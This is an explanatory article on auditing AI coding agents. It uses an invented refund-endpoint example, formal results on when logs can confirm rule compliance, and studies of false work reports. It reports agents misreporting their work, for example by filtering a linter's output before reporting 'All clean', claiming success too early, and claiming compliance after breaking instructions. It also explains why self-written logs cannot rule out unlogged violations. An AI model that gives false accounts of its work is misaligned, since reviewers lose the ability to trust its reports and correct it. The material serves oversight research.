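# Audit trails for AI coding agents: what recorded evidence of rule compliance can and cannot show a human reviewer

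## What does a coding agent leave behind, and who writes each record?

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by itself, editing files and running commands. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant code, writes and tests the change, and submits it for review. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot agent work this way. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security foundation, such tools now install packages, use the network and push code to shared servers on their own, and many developers let them do so without confirming each step.

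Teams give their agents rules, such as leaving a certain folder alone or asking before installing anything. A reviewer who later checks whether the agent followed them usually wasn't watching and has to work from records, which together form the audit trail. Each record has a writer, the person or program that produced it and so decided what it contains. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) asks anyone making a claim about an agent to name the writers of the records that would settle it, on the grounds that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

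### The model, the harness and the rule file

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. A second program, the harness, runs the model, executes the commands in the model's output and passes back the results. The harness usually writes the log as well.

In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a teaching agent called Ark whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. The harness first creates an empty memory. On each pass, it sends the model its standing instructions, the task and the memory so far. The model returns the name of one tool and its input: list the files in a folder, read a file, search for a phrase, run the tests, or finish. The harness runs the tool on the local machine and adds the request and the output to the memory. The loop ends when the model asks to finish or the number of passes reaches a cap.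 Commercial harnesses add much more to this loop, most importantly a tool that runs shell commands, the typed instructions developers use to operate a computer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's Codex and adds that every turn ends with a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The model generates this message, like all its output, from the conversation so far. No step in the loop Bolin describes compares the message with the tool outputs before the user reads it.

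The harness is the program between the model's request and any effect on the machine. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) walks through building one that controls both whether a proposed action runs and what enters the later history. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists controls that a harness may apply before a tool runs, including permission checks and a pause for a person's consent.

The rules sit in a rule file, a text file in the code repository (the folder that holds a project's source code and its history). Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md in its place, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules there because the harness summarizes long conversations, and early instructions can be lost.

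The model receives a rule in such a file as text. Valente, for example, noticed that Ark's model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never opened, so he added a sentence to its instructions telling it to read every file first. A model can still fail to follow such an instruction. OWASP also warns that a hostile contributor, or the agent itself, may edit the file, so an auditor needs to know which version was in force during the run.

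### A refund endpoint under five rules

In an invented example, an online shop keeps its payment software in a GitHub repository. A developer asks a coding agent to add a refund endpoint, an address where the shop's other programs can send refund requests. The rule file contains five rules.

- **R1:** Run the full test suite on the final commit.
- **R2:** Leave the migrations folder unchanged. (Migrations are scripts that alter the structure of the database.)
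- **R3:** Add no dependency without a person's approval. (A dependency is outside code that the project installs and relies on.)
- **R4:** Do not read customer data.
- **R5:** Refunds over 500 dollars need a manager's approval.

R1 to R4 apply to the agent while it works. R5 describes how the endpoint must behave once the shop uses it, so the manager's approval in R5 is separate from the approval in R3, which someone gives during the work.

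When the developer types the request, the harness loads the rule file and opens a session log, the step-by-step record of messages, commands and outputs. Papers also call this log a trajectory, trace or transcript. The agent searches the payment code, opens some files and begins to edit, and each step adds an entry to the log. The edits also form another record, the code change, which a reviewer will later see line by line against the old version.

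Next the agent runs the tests, small programs that call the payment code and compare the result with an expected value. The test program prints its output, including any failures, and the harness passes that output to the model and copies it into the log. If a test fails, the agent edits the code and runs the tests again. If the refund code needs a new library, R3 requires an approval, and the harness can pause the installation until the developer approves or refuses.

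With the code in place, the agent makes a commit, a saved snapshot of the project that carries an author, a time and a short message. It sends the commit to GitHub and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shop's main version, with a description for the reviewer. The new commit triggers the automated build: a separate server fetches the code, assembles the program, runs the tests and posts a pass or a fail beside the pull request. The agent, for its part, ends its turn with a closing message to the developer:

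"All tests pass, all rules followed."

The agent has put the same sentence in the pull request description. A colleague reads the pull request and, if satisfied, approves it on GitHub. The developer then merges the change. The closing message, commit message and pull request description are all forms of the work report, the agent's written account of what it did.

| Record | Writer | Who can change it afterwards |
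|---|---|---|
| Work report | The model | For the pull request description, anyone with edit rights, which may include the agent; for the closing message, anyone who can edit the session log |
| Session log | The harness | On a developer's machine, the developer and programs running under the same account; on a hosted service, its operator |
| Code change | The agent, through the harness's editing tools | Anyone with the right to push; an altered commit gets a new identifier |
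| Test output | The test program prints it, the harness copies it | Whoever can change the session log |
| Build result | The build server | The server's operator; whoever edits the tests or the build settings changes what the next build runs |
| Approval | The harness, for a click in the agent's window; GitHub, for a review of the pull request | Whoever can change the session log; GitHub |

### Where the records sit

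Who can change or delete a session log depends largely on where the agent runs. On a developer's own machine, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the developer's home directory. Anthropic states that operating-system file permissions are the only protection for these files. Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, but a user can delete them sooner or set a variable to prevent them from being written. According to Moonshot AI's *Data locations*, a user of its coding agent can likewise clear all sessions by deleting one folder and its index file. An agent that runs shell commands under the developer's account has the same access to such files as the developer, unless a permission rule or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) blocks it. This access is not evidence that any agent has changed or deleted its own logs.

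GitHub runs its hosted agent in a temporary environment and makes the session log available through its website. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) reports that each of that agent's commits has carried a permanent link to the log since March 2026. GitHub's *Manage and track agents* explains that the commits name Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author, and that they bear a digital signature, which GitHub displays as "Verified". The signature helps a reviewer establish where a commit came from, but not whether its message is accurate. Hosting changes who stores the log, but its entries still come from the system that ran the agent, and Zhao notes that by default nothing else records each action.

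The build server is a separate program that keeps its own record, but a coding agent can still affect what that record contains. The server runs the tests and follows the settings in the repository, and OWASP counts both among the files that coding agents modify.

Approvals need the most care because the word covers two different events. The harness records the developer clicking yes in the agent's window, while GitHub records a colleague approving the pull request. Zhao shows why the difference matters with a constructed case in which a firm requires a person to approve each outgoing email attachment through an authorization server, a system that issues permissions separately from the agent. The agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name for one message, but the server's complete log contains no permission that covers it. The confirmation establishes only that the agent's interface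 logged a click under that account. For the shop, an approval under R3 that exists only in the session log would be similarly weak evidence.

Sometimes no person approves an agent's action. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it labels risky instead of asking the developer. A log from such a session can record an installation but no human decision about it.

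### Why the work report becomes the main account

Many developers now hand a task to a coding agent, do something else and come back to a report, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They need that closing message more than a developer who watched the whole run would. Agents that run in the cloud return a report or a pull request instead of a live view of the work. Yang and colleagues judge that the report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the result.

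The length of the full log partly explains this. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) covers 45 real coding-agent sessions with 102,233 raw records and 20,577 tool executions, an average of more than 450 executions per session. Of these sessions, 42% spanned more than 24 hours. The sample is small, and other teams' sessions may be shorter. But even if a log were a tenth as long, few reviewers would read all of it when they could read a six-word answer instead.

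Agents depend on such accounts too. A large task may span several sessions, and an agent that resumes it with an empty context has to rely on what agents wrote down in earlier sessions. Within a single session, a harness can pass part of the work to a subagent, which is another model run with its own context. In Claude Code, the subagent's tool calls stay out of the main conversation, and the main agent receives only a summary. If the shop's agent had delegated the search for a suitable library, its claim of "all rules followed" would rest partly on the subagent's report.

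OWASP tells reviewers to go through every changed file and not to approve a change based on its description alone. This advice has some support, because Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 work reports they sampled.

### Self-reported and independently checked compliance

In the refund case, the developer has the agent's statement that it followed all five rules. If the developer has nothing else, compliance is *self-reported*, meaning the developer knows of it only from records written by the agent or the harness that runs it.

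The session log comes from the same party as the closing message. Suppose the developer finds an entry for the test command, followed by output without failures. This entry is much more specific than the closing message, and less likely to be distorted by careless wording, since the harness copies the output and the model does not have to describe it. But Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party, whose records remain its own even when it signs them.

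Compliance is *independently checked* when it is established by a test or record that the agent neither wrote nor could change. For R1, that could be a build server's result for the final commit, provided the server runs the full test suite and the agent could not alter the tests or the build settings. For R4, it could be the customer database's own access log. The database would then be a second writer, which is a system that keeps its own record of the same actions and is outside the control of both the agent and the harness. Financial control has long relied on this kind of separation. One person approves a payment, another makes it, and the approval goes into an independent record.

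Both terms describe how someone learns about compliance, not whether the agent complied. An agent may follow all five rules even when its own report is the only evidence that it did.

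## When does a record settle whether a rule was followed?

The sentence "All tests pass, all rules followed" gives a reviewer little to check because it omits the version of the rule file, the actions it covers and the records that would confirm it. Zhao offers a method for fixing such statements before anyone reads a log, and proves, within a simple model, that some kinds of record can never confirm them.

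### Four things to fix before reading the records

By Zhao's definition, a claim about an agent is *auditable* when it specifies:

- the policy, and which version of it applies;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers;
- the decision rule, meaning what evidence would lead to which verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. "All rules followed" is slightly more specific because the rules are written in a file, but that file may have changed during the run.

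A person who has already seen the records can adjust the claim to fit them, so it is better to settle all four beforehand. For example, a developer who finds an unapproved library in the payment code might decide that R3 only ever applied to libraries that run in production.

Zhao takes this structure from professional auditing. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial accounts, requires a practitioner to check several conditions before accepting a job, including that the subject matter is appropriate, the criteria are suitable, and the practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence. In Zhao's version, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period as the subject matter, and the records as the evidence. Zhao leaves out sampling, the auditor's independence, and materiality (whether an error is large enough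 to matter). An unapproved formatting tool therefore counts against R3 as much as an unapproved payment library.

An earlier framework from the same research group, *Auditable Agents* (2026), judges whether a single action complied with a policy. Zhao extends it to claims about many actions, with three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that an action within the claim's scope broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should hold the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
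- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

A well-formed claim can still be impossible to settle, for instance because a server lost its log. Rewording the claim won't help, and the team has to keep better records next time.

### Identical records, different histories

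Zhao's model has two kinds of writer. The *audited party* (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit an action from its records but never records one it did not take. An *independent writer*, such as a mail server run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. In the model, an approval that an independent writer records under a signed-in account counts as the account holder's own.

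A decision rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose two possible histories of a run leave the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". Zhao calls this the same-records lemma.

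R4, the ban on reading customer data, is an example. In one run, the agent opens only source files. In another, it also queries the customer table, but the session log has no entry for the query. A reviewer who has only the session log cannot tell the two runs apart.

Three corollaries follow from the lemma.

A sound audit rule never returns "supported" if, whatever happened during the run, one more violation could have occurred without changing the independent records that the auditor reads. If the claim of compliance is already false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, the same run could have included one more violation that the audited party left out of its log. The records would be the same but the claim would be false, so by the lemma the rule cannot return "supported". An auditor who reads only the audited party's records is always in this position.

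**Authorization.** Some policies require a person to approve each action along with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email or the name and version of a package. An approval for "a PDF library" doesn't establish that anyone approved the particular package the agent installed. If the independent records don't show the required approval for some action, a sound rule for judging compliance cannot return "supported", because the same records could exist if nobody gave the approval and the agent's interface logged a confirmation anyway.

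**Integrity versus completeness.** A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the harness wrote them, and it is complete if it contains every relevant event. Signatures and hash chains (in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before) protect integrity. But if a violation was never logged, the signatures and fingerprints are unaffected, and the log still passes verification. These protections therefore cannot restore support that the coverage corollary rules out. *Auditable Agents* grades the integrity of records from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed, and even a signed log can lack the entry for a violation.

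A false record also passes any check of its form if every field is properly filled in. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) relies on Zhao's result in studying records that explain official decisions. Brandes took three synthetic records and made 164 variants, each with one defect. An automatic format check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others, including one whose claim, rule and scope were empty. Brandes wrote both the format and the records, so the figures do not measure how often real records are defective, but the point about false records does not depend on them.

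*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a separate formal model. In that model, an internal audit that uses the provider's logs and the same family of AI models as the audited agent finds nothing in the worst case. This result follows from the formal model's rule about which evidence counts, so it is not empirical evidence for Zhao's result. Neither work measures how often agents leave violations out of their logs. Zhao's proofs show only that the logs alone cannot rule out such omissions.

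### Why one exception is enough

It is much easier to contradict a claim that an agent followed a rule than to support it. Suppose a policy requires an approval for each action. If accurate records show one action within the claim's scope, and a complete approval log contains no approval that covers it, the claim is false, however many other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation.

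A reviewer can therefore search the agent's own log for violations and may well find some. If the search finds none, the claim that the agent followed the rule remains undecidable. An independent record does not automatically change this, because Zhao's corollaries state only necessary conditions for supporting the claim. For example, the mail server's log can help support it only if the agent has no other way to send mail.

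Zhao applies the method to the constructed email case, in which the firm claims "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a permission that a person had approved beforehand, under version 3 of the policy. The agent's configuration cannot settle this claim because it contains no record of any email. For one email, the records from the agent's log, the authorization server and the mail gateway match on the recipient and the attachment, so that email complied. The March claim still needs the same match for every other delivery. The email with a confirmation but no permission contradicts the March claim. Another email is undecidable because the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists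 three emails, but the gateway delivered four. The extra email may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so it is also undecidable.

The case illustrates the reasoning but does not show that auditors can apply it reliably. Zhao did not test the method, but proposes a trial in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records, and count the correct and incorrect verdicts.

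### Applying the method to R3 and R4

The refund example needs a separate worksheet for each rule. In the worksheet for R3, the shop has added an internal package server. Every installation must go through this server, which releases a package only after a signed-in person has approved it.

| | R3: no dependency without a person's approval | R4: do not read customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | The rule file in the commit where the agent started | The same file, with a list of the tables and files that count as customer data |
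| Actions and period | Every dependency added between the starting commit and the final commit | Every read by the agent during the session |
| Records and writers | The final code (written by the agent, stored by GitHub); the approval log (written by the package server) | The access log (written by the customer database); access logs for any copies of the data |
| Contradicted if | One added package has no prior approval for its name and version in a complete approval log | The records show one read and trace it to the agent |
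| Supported if | Every added package has such an approval, or there are no added packages | The logs cover every route to the data and show no read by the agent |

For R3, coverage is fairly easy. A dependency the agent added is present in the final code, so the reviewer can compare the code before and after instead of relying on the agent to list its additions. The comparison has to include the source files as well as the project's list of packages, since an agent could copy outside code straight into a source file.

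The approval is harder to establish because, without the package server, its only record is a click in the session log. R3 is therefore undecidable under the authorization corollary for any library the agent added. Such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", according to a draft Zhao quotes from the IETF, an internet standards body.

The package server solves this problem because the agent does not write the server's approval log. A person could approve several named packages at once, and Zhao prefers such limited batches to a separate confirmation for every action, which may encourage people to approve whatever the machine proposes. Even a perfect approval log cannot show whether the person understood what they were approving.

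R4 involves no approval, and a single read by the agent breaks it. But reading leaves no trace in the finished code, so the verdict depends on what the logs cover. If the session log contains no query to the customer table, the claim is undecidable. If the database's own log shows a read by an account that only the agent uses, the claim is contradicted. If the agent works under the developer's account, that read may have been the developer's, and the reviewer faces the problem of the fourth email.

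A clean database log is not enough to show that R4 was followed. Customer records may also exist in a backup, a spreadsheet or a set of test data, and the database does not log reads of those copies. The worksheet's list of protected files is therefore an important part of any claim that R4 was followed.

Financial auditors already accept logs as evidence that something did not happen. *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), describes users who have unauthorized access to a program but cannot reach or modify the logs that track access. An auditor may inspect those logs for evidence that the users did not enter the program. It is essential that the users cannot reach or modify the logs, and a session log on the developer's own machine would often fail that condition.

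There may be a simpler way to support R4. Zhao requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, and an independent record of each action is only one form of evidence Zhao accepts. If the shop runs its agent in a sandbox with no connection to the customer database and no copy of its data, and a system outside the agent's control enforces that restriction for the whole session, the agent cannot have read the data. The reviewer would have to establish that the restriction was in force, which is likely to be easier than reconstructing every read.

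### What changes if agents also invent actions

The assumption that the audited party omits actions but never invents them does not always hold. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported fixing a database's initialization although its code discarded every instruction meant to set up the tables. People can also falsify records, and Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues doing so.

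Financial auditors check both whether a company's recorded transactions took place and whether the company recorded every transaction it should have. ISA 315, the international standard on identifying risks of error in accounts, calls these *occurrence* and *completeness*, in definitions reproduced by ACCA, a professional body for accountants. AUASB explains that the two tests work in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries from the accounts and looks for evidence behind each one. To test completeness, the auditor starts from items that ought to be in the accounts and checks whether they are there.

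Zhao borrows this pair of concepts and recommends comparing the agent's log with an independent record to find entries that appear in only one of them. This guards against invented entries, even though the formal model excludes them. *Hearsay* (2026) applies the same two-way comparison to the logs of agent harnesses.

Most of the formal results hold without the assumption. The same-records lemma applies to any two histories with identical records, however those records came about. The three corollaries also hold, because their proofs need only histories in which the audited party omits a violation or logs an approval that nobody gave, and these remain possible when agents can also invent actions. Dropping the assumption adds histories and removes none. A sound rule must be right in all of them, so "supported" can become harder to reach but not easier.

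The proof of the result about contradiction assumes that every logged action took place. If agents can invent actions, an entry in the agent's own log no longer proves a violation, and the auditor needs an independent record that shows the action and traces it to the agent. The evidence for Zhao's unapproved email would not meet this standard. The gateway's record proves that someone sent the email, but because the account is shared, only the agent's log links it to the agent. The case would be undecidable until the gateway could identify the program that sent the email.

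A violation recorded in an agent's own log is strong evidence that the agent broke the rule. The entry could be false, but a false record of a violation seems far less likely than a false record of compliance.

The assumption that agents never invent actions matters more for rules that require an action, such as R1. If it holds, a log entry for a full test run on the final commit proves that the run took place, and the agent's own log is enough. If agents can invent actions, the same entry could appear even though no tests ran, so the claim is undecidable. Zhao's verdicts concern claims that every action met a policy, so the paper does not cover rules that require an action, such as an instruction to run the tests or to read every file before editing.

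Invented entries are more plausible in some records than in others. Zhao's single audited party includes both the model and the harness. The model can put a test run that never happened in the work report, but an invented run would enter the session log only through a fault in the harness or through a person or program with access to the file. The assumption that nothing is invented is therefore a reasonable approximation for many session logs but a poor one for work reports.

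### Evidence that only shifts the odds

A sound rule is a stricter standard than auditors apply. Even the higher of the two levels of assurance in ISAE 3000 only requires the practitioner to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level". Similarly, a reviewer deciding whether to approve a pull request may never get a record that rules out every violation, but still needs to know how much confidence to place in the records they have.

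Probability theory provides a way to work this out. The *prior odds* are the probability that the agent complied divided by the probability that it did not, before the reviewer considers the new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of that evidence if the agent complied, divided by its probability if the agent did not. The reviewer multiplies the two to get the *posterior odds*, which take the evidence into account:

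posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents comply with a certain rule in 80% of runs, so the prior odds of compliance are 4 to 1. They write "complied" in the work report in 100% of compliant runs and 90% of non-compliant ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.00 / 0.90, or about 1.11. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 4.44 to 1. That is a probability of 4.44 / 5.44, or about 82%, so the report raises the reviewer's confidence by less than two percentage points.

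Now suppose the reviewer has an independent check instead, which passes 98% of compliant runs and 10% of non-compliant ones. The likelihood ratio is 9.8, the posterior odds are 39.2 to 1, and the probability of compliance is about 97.5%. The same results appear if one counts 1,000 changes:

| Evidence | Among 800 compliant changes | Among 200 non-compliant changes | Share compliant, given this evidence |
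|---|---|---|---|
| Report says "complied" | 800 | 180 | 800 of 980, about 82% |
| Check passes | 784 | 20 | 784 of 804, about 97.5% |

The check wrongly fails 16 compliant changes, while the report never describes a compliant change as a violation. The check is still much better evidence of compliance, because it seldom passes a change that breaks the rule.

In this example, a report of a breach is far more informative than a report of compliance. Breaches are reported for 20 of the 1,000 changes, and all 20 are real violations. Compliance is reported for the other 980, but 180 of those are also violations. Zhao's asymmetry thus has a counterpart in probabilities, since the same writer's record can be good evidence of a violation but poor evidence of compliance.

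The three verdicts are extreme cases of this scheme. A record can support a claim in Zhao's strict sense only if a non-compliant run could not have produced it. If one could have, the claim is formally undecidable, but the probability of compliance may still be anywhere from very low to very high. In the example, the claim remains undecidable after a passing check, even though the probability of compliance is 97.5%. A reviewer who assigned every undecidable claim a 50% probability would ignore useful evidence.

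In *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, Derks, de Swart and colleagues similarly measure the strength of evidence in financial audits with the Bayes factor, which equals the likelihood ratio when both hypotheses fully specify the probability of the evidence.

These figures depend on what share of changes comply to begin with. If only half do, the same report leaves the reviewer about 53% sure that a change complied, and the same check leaves the reviewer about 91% sure.

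A reviewer can correctly multiply the likelihood ratios of two records only if, once it is known whether the agent complied, neither record makes the other more or less likely. The shop's agent put the same sentence in its closing message and in the pull request description, so the description adds no evidence for a reviewer who has read the message. A second agent's agreement may also add little. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* counts as one opinion the agreement of two agents that run on the same substrate.

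The calculation is only as accurate as the rates used in it, and a reviewer cannot get those rates from the agents' reports alone. To estimate how often agents claim compliance after breaking a rule, someone first has to identify non-compliant runs by other means, then read what the agents reported about them.

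## How far can an agent's own report of its work be trusted?

Most of the evidence about work reports comes from researchers who check a report's claims against the session log and count how many don't match. A reviewer can use these counts to estimate how often an ordinary report contains something false, but not to calculate a likelihood ratio.

The log is one of the audited party's own records, so a false claim that agrees with it will pass, and such claims are missing from the resulting rates.

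### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim?

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, and took one report from each session that had one. They excluded messages that were not work reports and a few they could not classify, which left 435 reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the result.

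They called a claim faithful if the records supported it for the conditions and code version it referred to, and unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it asserted something identifiable that went beyond them. A missing test alone did not count against a claim. If an agent adds a refund endpoint and writes "added the refund endpoint", the claim is faithful even though nobody has tried the endpoint. Where the records could not settle a claim, they left it unresolved, much as Zhao's auditor would return "undecidable".

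Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 two, and 57 three or more.

Individual claims are faithful more often than whole reports. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on 2,356 of the claims, and the error rates they published for it imply that about 480 of those claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. The reports averaged almost six claims each, so even a modest error rate per claim affects many reports. The unfaithful claims cluster, so they affect fewer reports than if they were spread at random, in which case well over half would contain one. A reviewer who finds one false claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest.

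Yang and colleagues present the 37% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session, so reports from sessions with many reports were less likely to be selected. Claims they left unresolved or failed to extract don't count against a report, which lowers the figure. SWE-chat is also a single collection, from developers who chose to record their sessions and publish the logs, so it overrepresents early adopters and contains no proprietary company code.

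The sample behind the 37% figure covers claims of every kind, including wrong counts and mistaken explanations, and few of them concern a rule file. The figure is therefore not the probability that the sentence "all rules followed" is false.

### False reports about broken instructions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of compliance. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, drawn from SWE-chat and one other source. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, then sorted the 16,118 that passed a second check by what had gone wrong. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. Only violations of an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were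 more common.

In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also violated an instruction. The agent in these cases reported meeting a condition the developer had set, although something was visibly missing. These percentages imply that about 1,000 of roughly 6,200 violations, or 16%, came with a false report.

That is the closest available figure for how often an agent claims compliance after breaking a rule, and it is probably too low. The labels covered only the most central features of each episode, so a routine "done" at the end of a message may not have been labeled. The episodes also include only cases where a developer objected, and a convincing false report makes developers less likely to notice that an instruction was broken.

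Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting grew as a share of all episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so agents may not be misreporting more often than they used to. Command-line sessions are more common in the later months, which may explain part of the growth. Misreporting makes up 26.66% of episodes when developers run the agent from the command line and 20.36% when they use it inside a code editor. Within each group the share still rose, but not by enough to rule out chance.

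### What the false claims look like

Yang and colleagues built their taxonomy from a separate set of cases. They began with 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem or corrected it. This produced 395 claims. They compared each claim with the records instead of relying on the admission alone, and dropped 56 because the records did not show the state of the work clearly enough to establish it.

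Two authors independently sorted the remaining 339 claims. Their agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They arrived at four categories and eleven subtypes.

| Category | What goes wrong | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | The report misdescribes something in the record | 45 (13.3%) | Quantities (11), actions (13), check outcomes (21) |
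| Misattributed evidence | The report credits real work or information to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong source (3), wrong object (13), wrong version or state (12) |
| Overstated success | The report claims more than the work achieved | 235 (69.3%) | Completeness (110), handling of conditions (71), intermediate results offered as proof (56) |
| Faulty technical explanations | The report gives an unproven cause or a wrong rule | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported causes (25), incorrect rules (17) |

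The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to several categories.

**Misreported observations.** One agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting, but filtered the output to keep only the lines marked "Checked". It then reported "All clean" based on the remaining line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." That line shows that Biome checked 236 files and changed nothing, but it doesn't rule out errors, because Biome can print the same line alongside error messages, which the filter would have removed. A later check did find a formatting error. A reviewer who opened the session log would also see only the filtered line.

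An agent may cite a real result as evidence about the wrong version of the code. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. The same mistake is easy to make with R1 in the refund example, because output from a test run on an earlier commit looks just as good.

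**Overstated success.** A third agent had to update an existing pull request. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, which is that person's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to the main repository. The tests and the push were real, but the pull request had not changed. (What passing tests can establish is a question of its own.)

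This category accounts for more than two thirds of the claims. Sometimes a required part is missing, as in the pull request. Sometimes the work fails under a condition the agent said it had covered. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested only 100 each time. In the shop, a refund endpoint would fail R5 in the same way if it required a manager's approval only for requests from the website and other programs could also send refunds.

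In other cases, the agent treats a partial check as proof of the final result. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service, saw the plugin start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it.

An agent's report can present an untested technical explanation as fact. In an audio application that produced no sound, a subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The main agent's report stated as fact that the component produced a stream that "doesn't carry audio data", though no observation had isolated that component as the cause. The agent wrote a replacement that built without errors, but a successful build doesn't show what caused the silence. A later bypass of the wider audio chain also couldn't show whether this component or another part of the chain was responsible.

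The last case also shows how a claim can gain certainty as it passes between agents. The report omitted the subagent's "might", so a developer who read only the report could not know that the original claim was tentative.

In many of these cases the agent did real work but claimed a broader result than that work supported, and a true detail such as "225 tests passed" can make the overclaim harder to spot. Yang and colleagues recommend that the agent state in its report which version a claim concerns, under what conditions it checked the claim, which record supports it, and what remains unchecked. In the plugin case, for instance, the agent could have reported that the test with the stand-in succeeded but that startup with the real service was still untested. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports help readers make better decisions.

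The selection method affects the percentages, because each case required a user who noticed a problem and an agent that admitted it. A user soon notices a plugin that hangs or a pull request that still shows conflicts. A false claim that the agent never read customer data would produce no such symptom, so few users would challenge it. Overstated success may therefore make up a larger share of the taxonomy than of all unfaithful claims, while false claims about rules like R4 may hardly appear in it.

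### What a false claim costs after someone notices

Yang and colleagues also traced what happened after the challenge in 286 cases. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded time, which covers the agent's responses and the commands it ran. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but in a tenth of cases the recorded time exceeded 32 minutes. These times do not measure human effort, because they leave out the time between the agent's message and the user's next one, when a developer might be reading, testing or thinking.

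Some of this work would have been necessary even if the agent's first report had been accurate. In the pull request case, the user objected because the page still showed conflicts. The agent pushed to another branch name, which changed nothing, then discovered the fork, pushed the existing commit there and confirmed that the pull request now contained it. That final push was necessary in any case, but an accurate first report could have spared the user from having to discover that it was missing.

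A language model labeled 40.28% of users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. False reporting doesn't explain the whole difference, because broken software annoys people even when the agent reports it accurately.

These consequences come only from false claims that somebody caught. If a reviewer had believed a false "all rules followed" and merged the refund endpoint, the problem would have surfaced later or not at all, and no session log would show the consequences.

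### Admissions of failure hold up better than claims of success

SWE-chat shows agents working for real users, whose tasks vary and whose requirements are often vague. A benchmark is less realistic, but its tasks are fixed and its records are more complete. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 tasks that required them to build, extend or improve another agent. For the building and improvement tasks, they compared each final report with the coding agent's logged actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received while working.

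They counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it. Yang and colleagues used a broader standard, also counting claims that went beyond the evidence.

| | Building a new agent | Improving an existing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that assert completion | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admit partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
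| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

In the building tasks, the records contradicted 6 of the 42 reports, or about 14%. All six were among the 23 that claimed completion, so a reader can expect the records to contradict about a quarter of such claims. None of the 21 reports that admitted a shortfall, across both kinds of task, conflicted with the records. This fits the earlier point that an agent's report can be more reliable when it admits a breach than when it claims compliance. But the sample is small, and even if 13% of all such admissions were false, a sample of 21 would contain no false ones about one time in twenty.

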